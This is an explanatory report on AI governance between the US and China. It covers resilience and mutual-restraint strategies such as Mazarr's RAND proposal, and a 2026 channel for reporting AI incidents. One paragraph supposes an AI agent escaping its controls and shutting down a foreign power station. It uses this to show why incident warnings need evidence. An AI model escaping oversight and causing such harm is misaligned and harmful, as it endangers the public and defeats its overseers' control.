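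Clancy put the model in an appendix because the benefit seemed too small to change his results much. Based on how much science usually lowers death rates, he estimates that an extra year's worth of better science would cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 0.26%. It would have to cut that risk by about 2% to make extinction less likely overall, because it would also start the dangerous period a year earlier.

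### Resilience and mutual restraint

Treaties take years, so some researchers have looked for policies that could work while technology is changing quickly. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy borrows from the measures that stabilized the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, which it could start doing without anyone else's agreement. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible.

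*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes combining resilience with mutual promises. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and protect its infrastructure. Mazarr compares this to second-strike capability, because an attacker could never expect to escape retaliation. He contrasts it with deterrence by threatened sabotage, which depends on being ready to attack first.

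Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. His plan depends more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country control. If he is right, a country that falls behind has time to respond, and the commitment problem is mild. If AI advances suddenly, the stronger side could break its promise with few consequences, and the plan would depend almost entirely on resilience. China might also find it hard to tell whether American investment is meant to avoid falling behind or to win.

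### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

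The channel could prevent a government from mistaking the actions of an escaped AI agent for an attack by another government. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its controls and shuts down a Chinese power station. A quick warning might persuade Chinese officials that the US government hadn't attacked them. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning, so the message would need supporting evidence, such as the company's records.

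Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could also cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

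In late November 2026 the channel was still more of an agreement than a working system. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements include this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December.

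Hotlines let rival governments explain military movements that might otherwise be misread. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship near Egypt, President Johnson used the hotline that Washington and Moscow had set up in 1963 to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate. But a hotline helps only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
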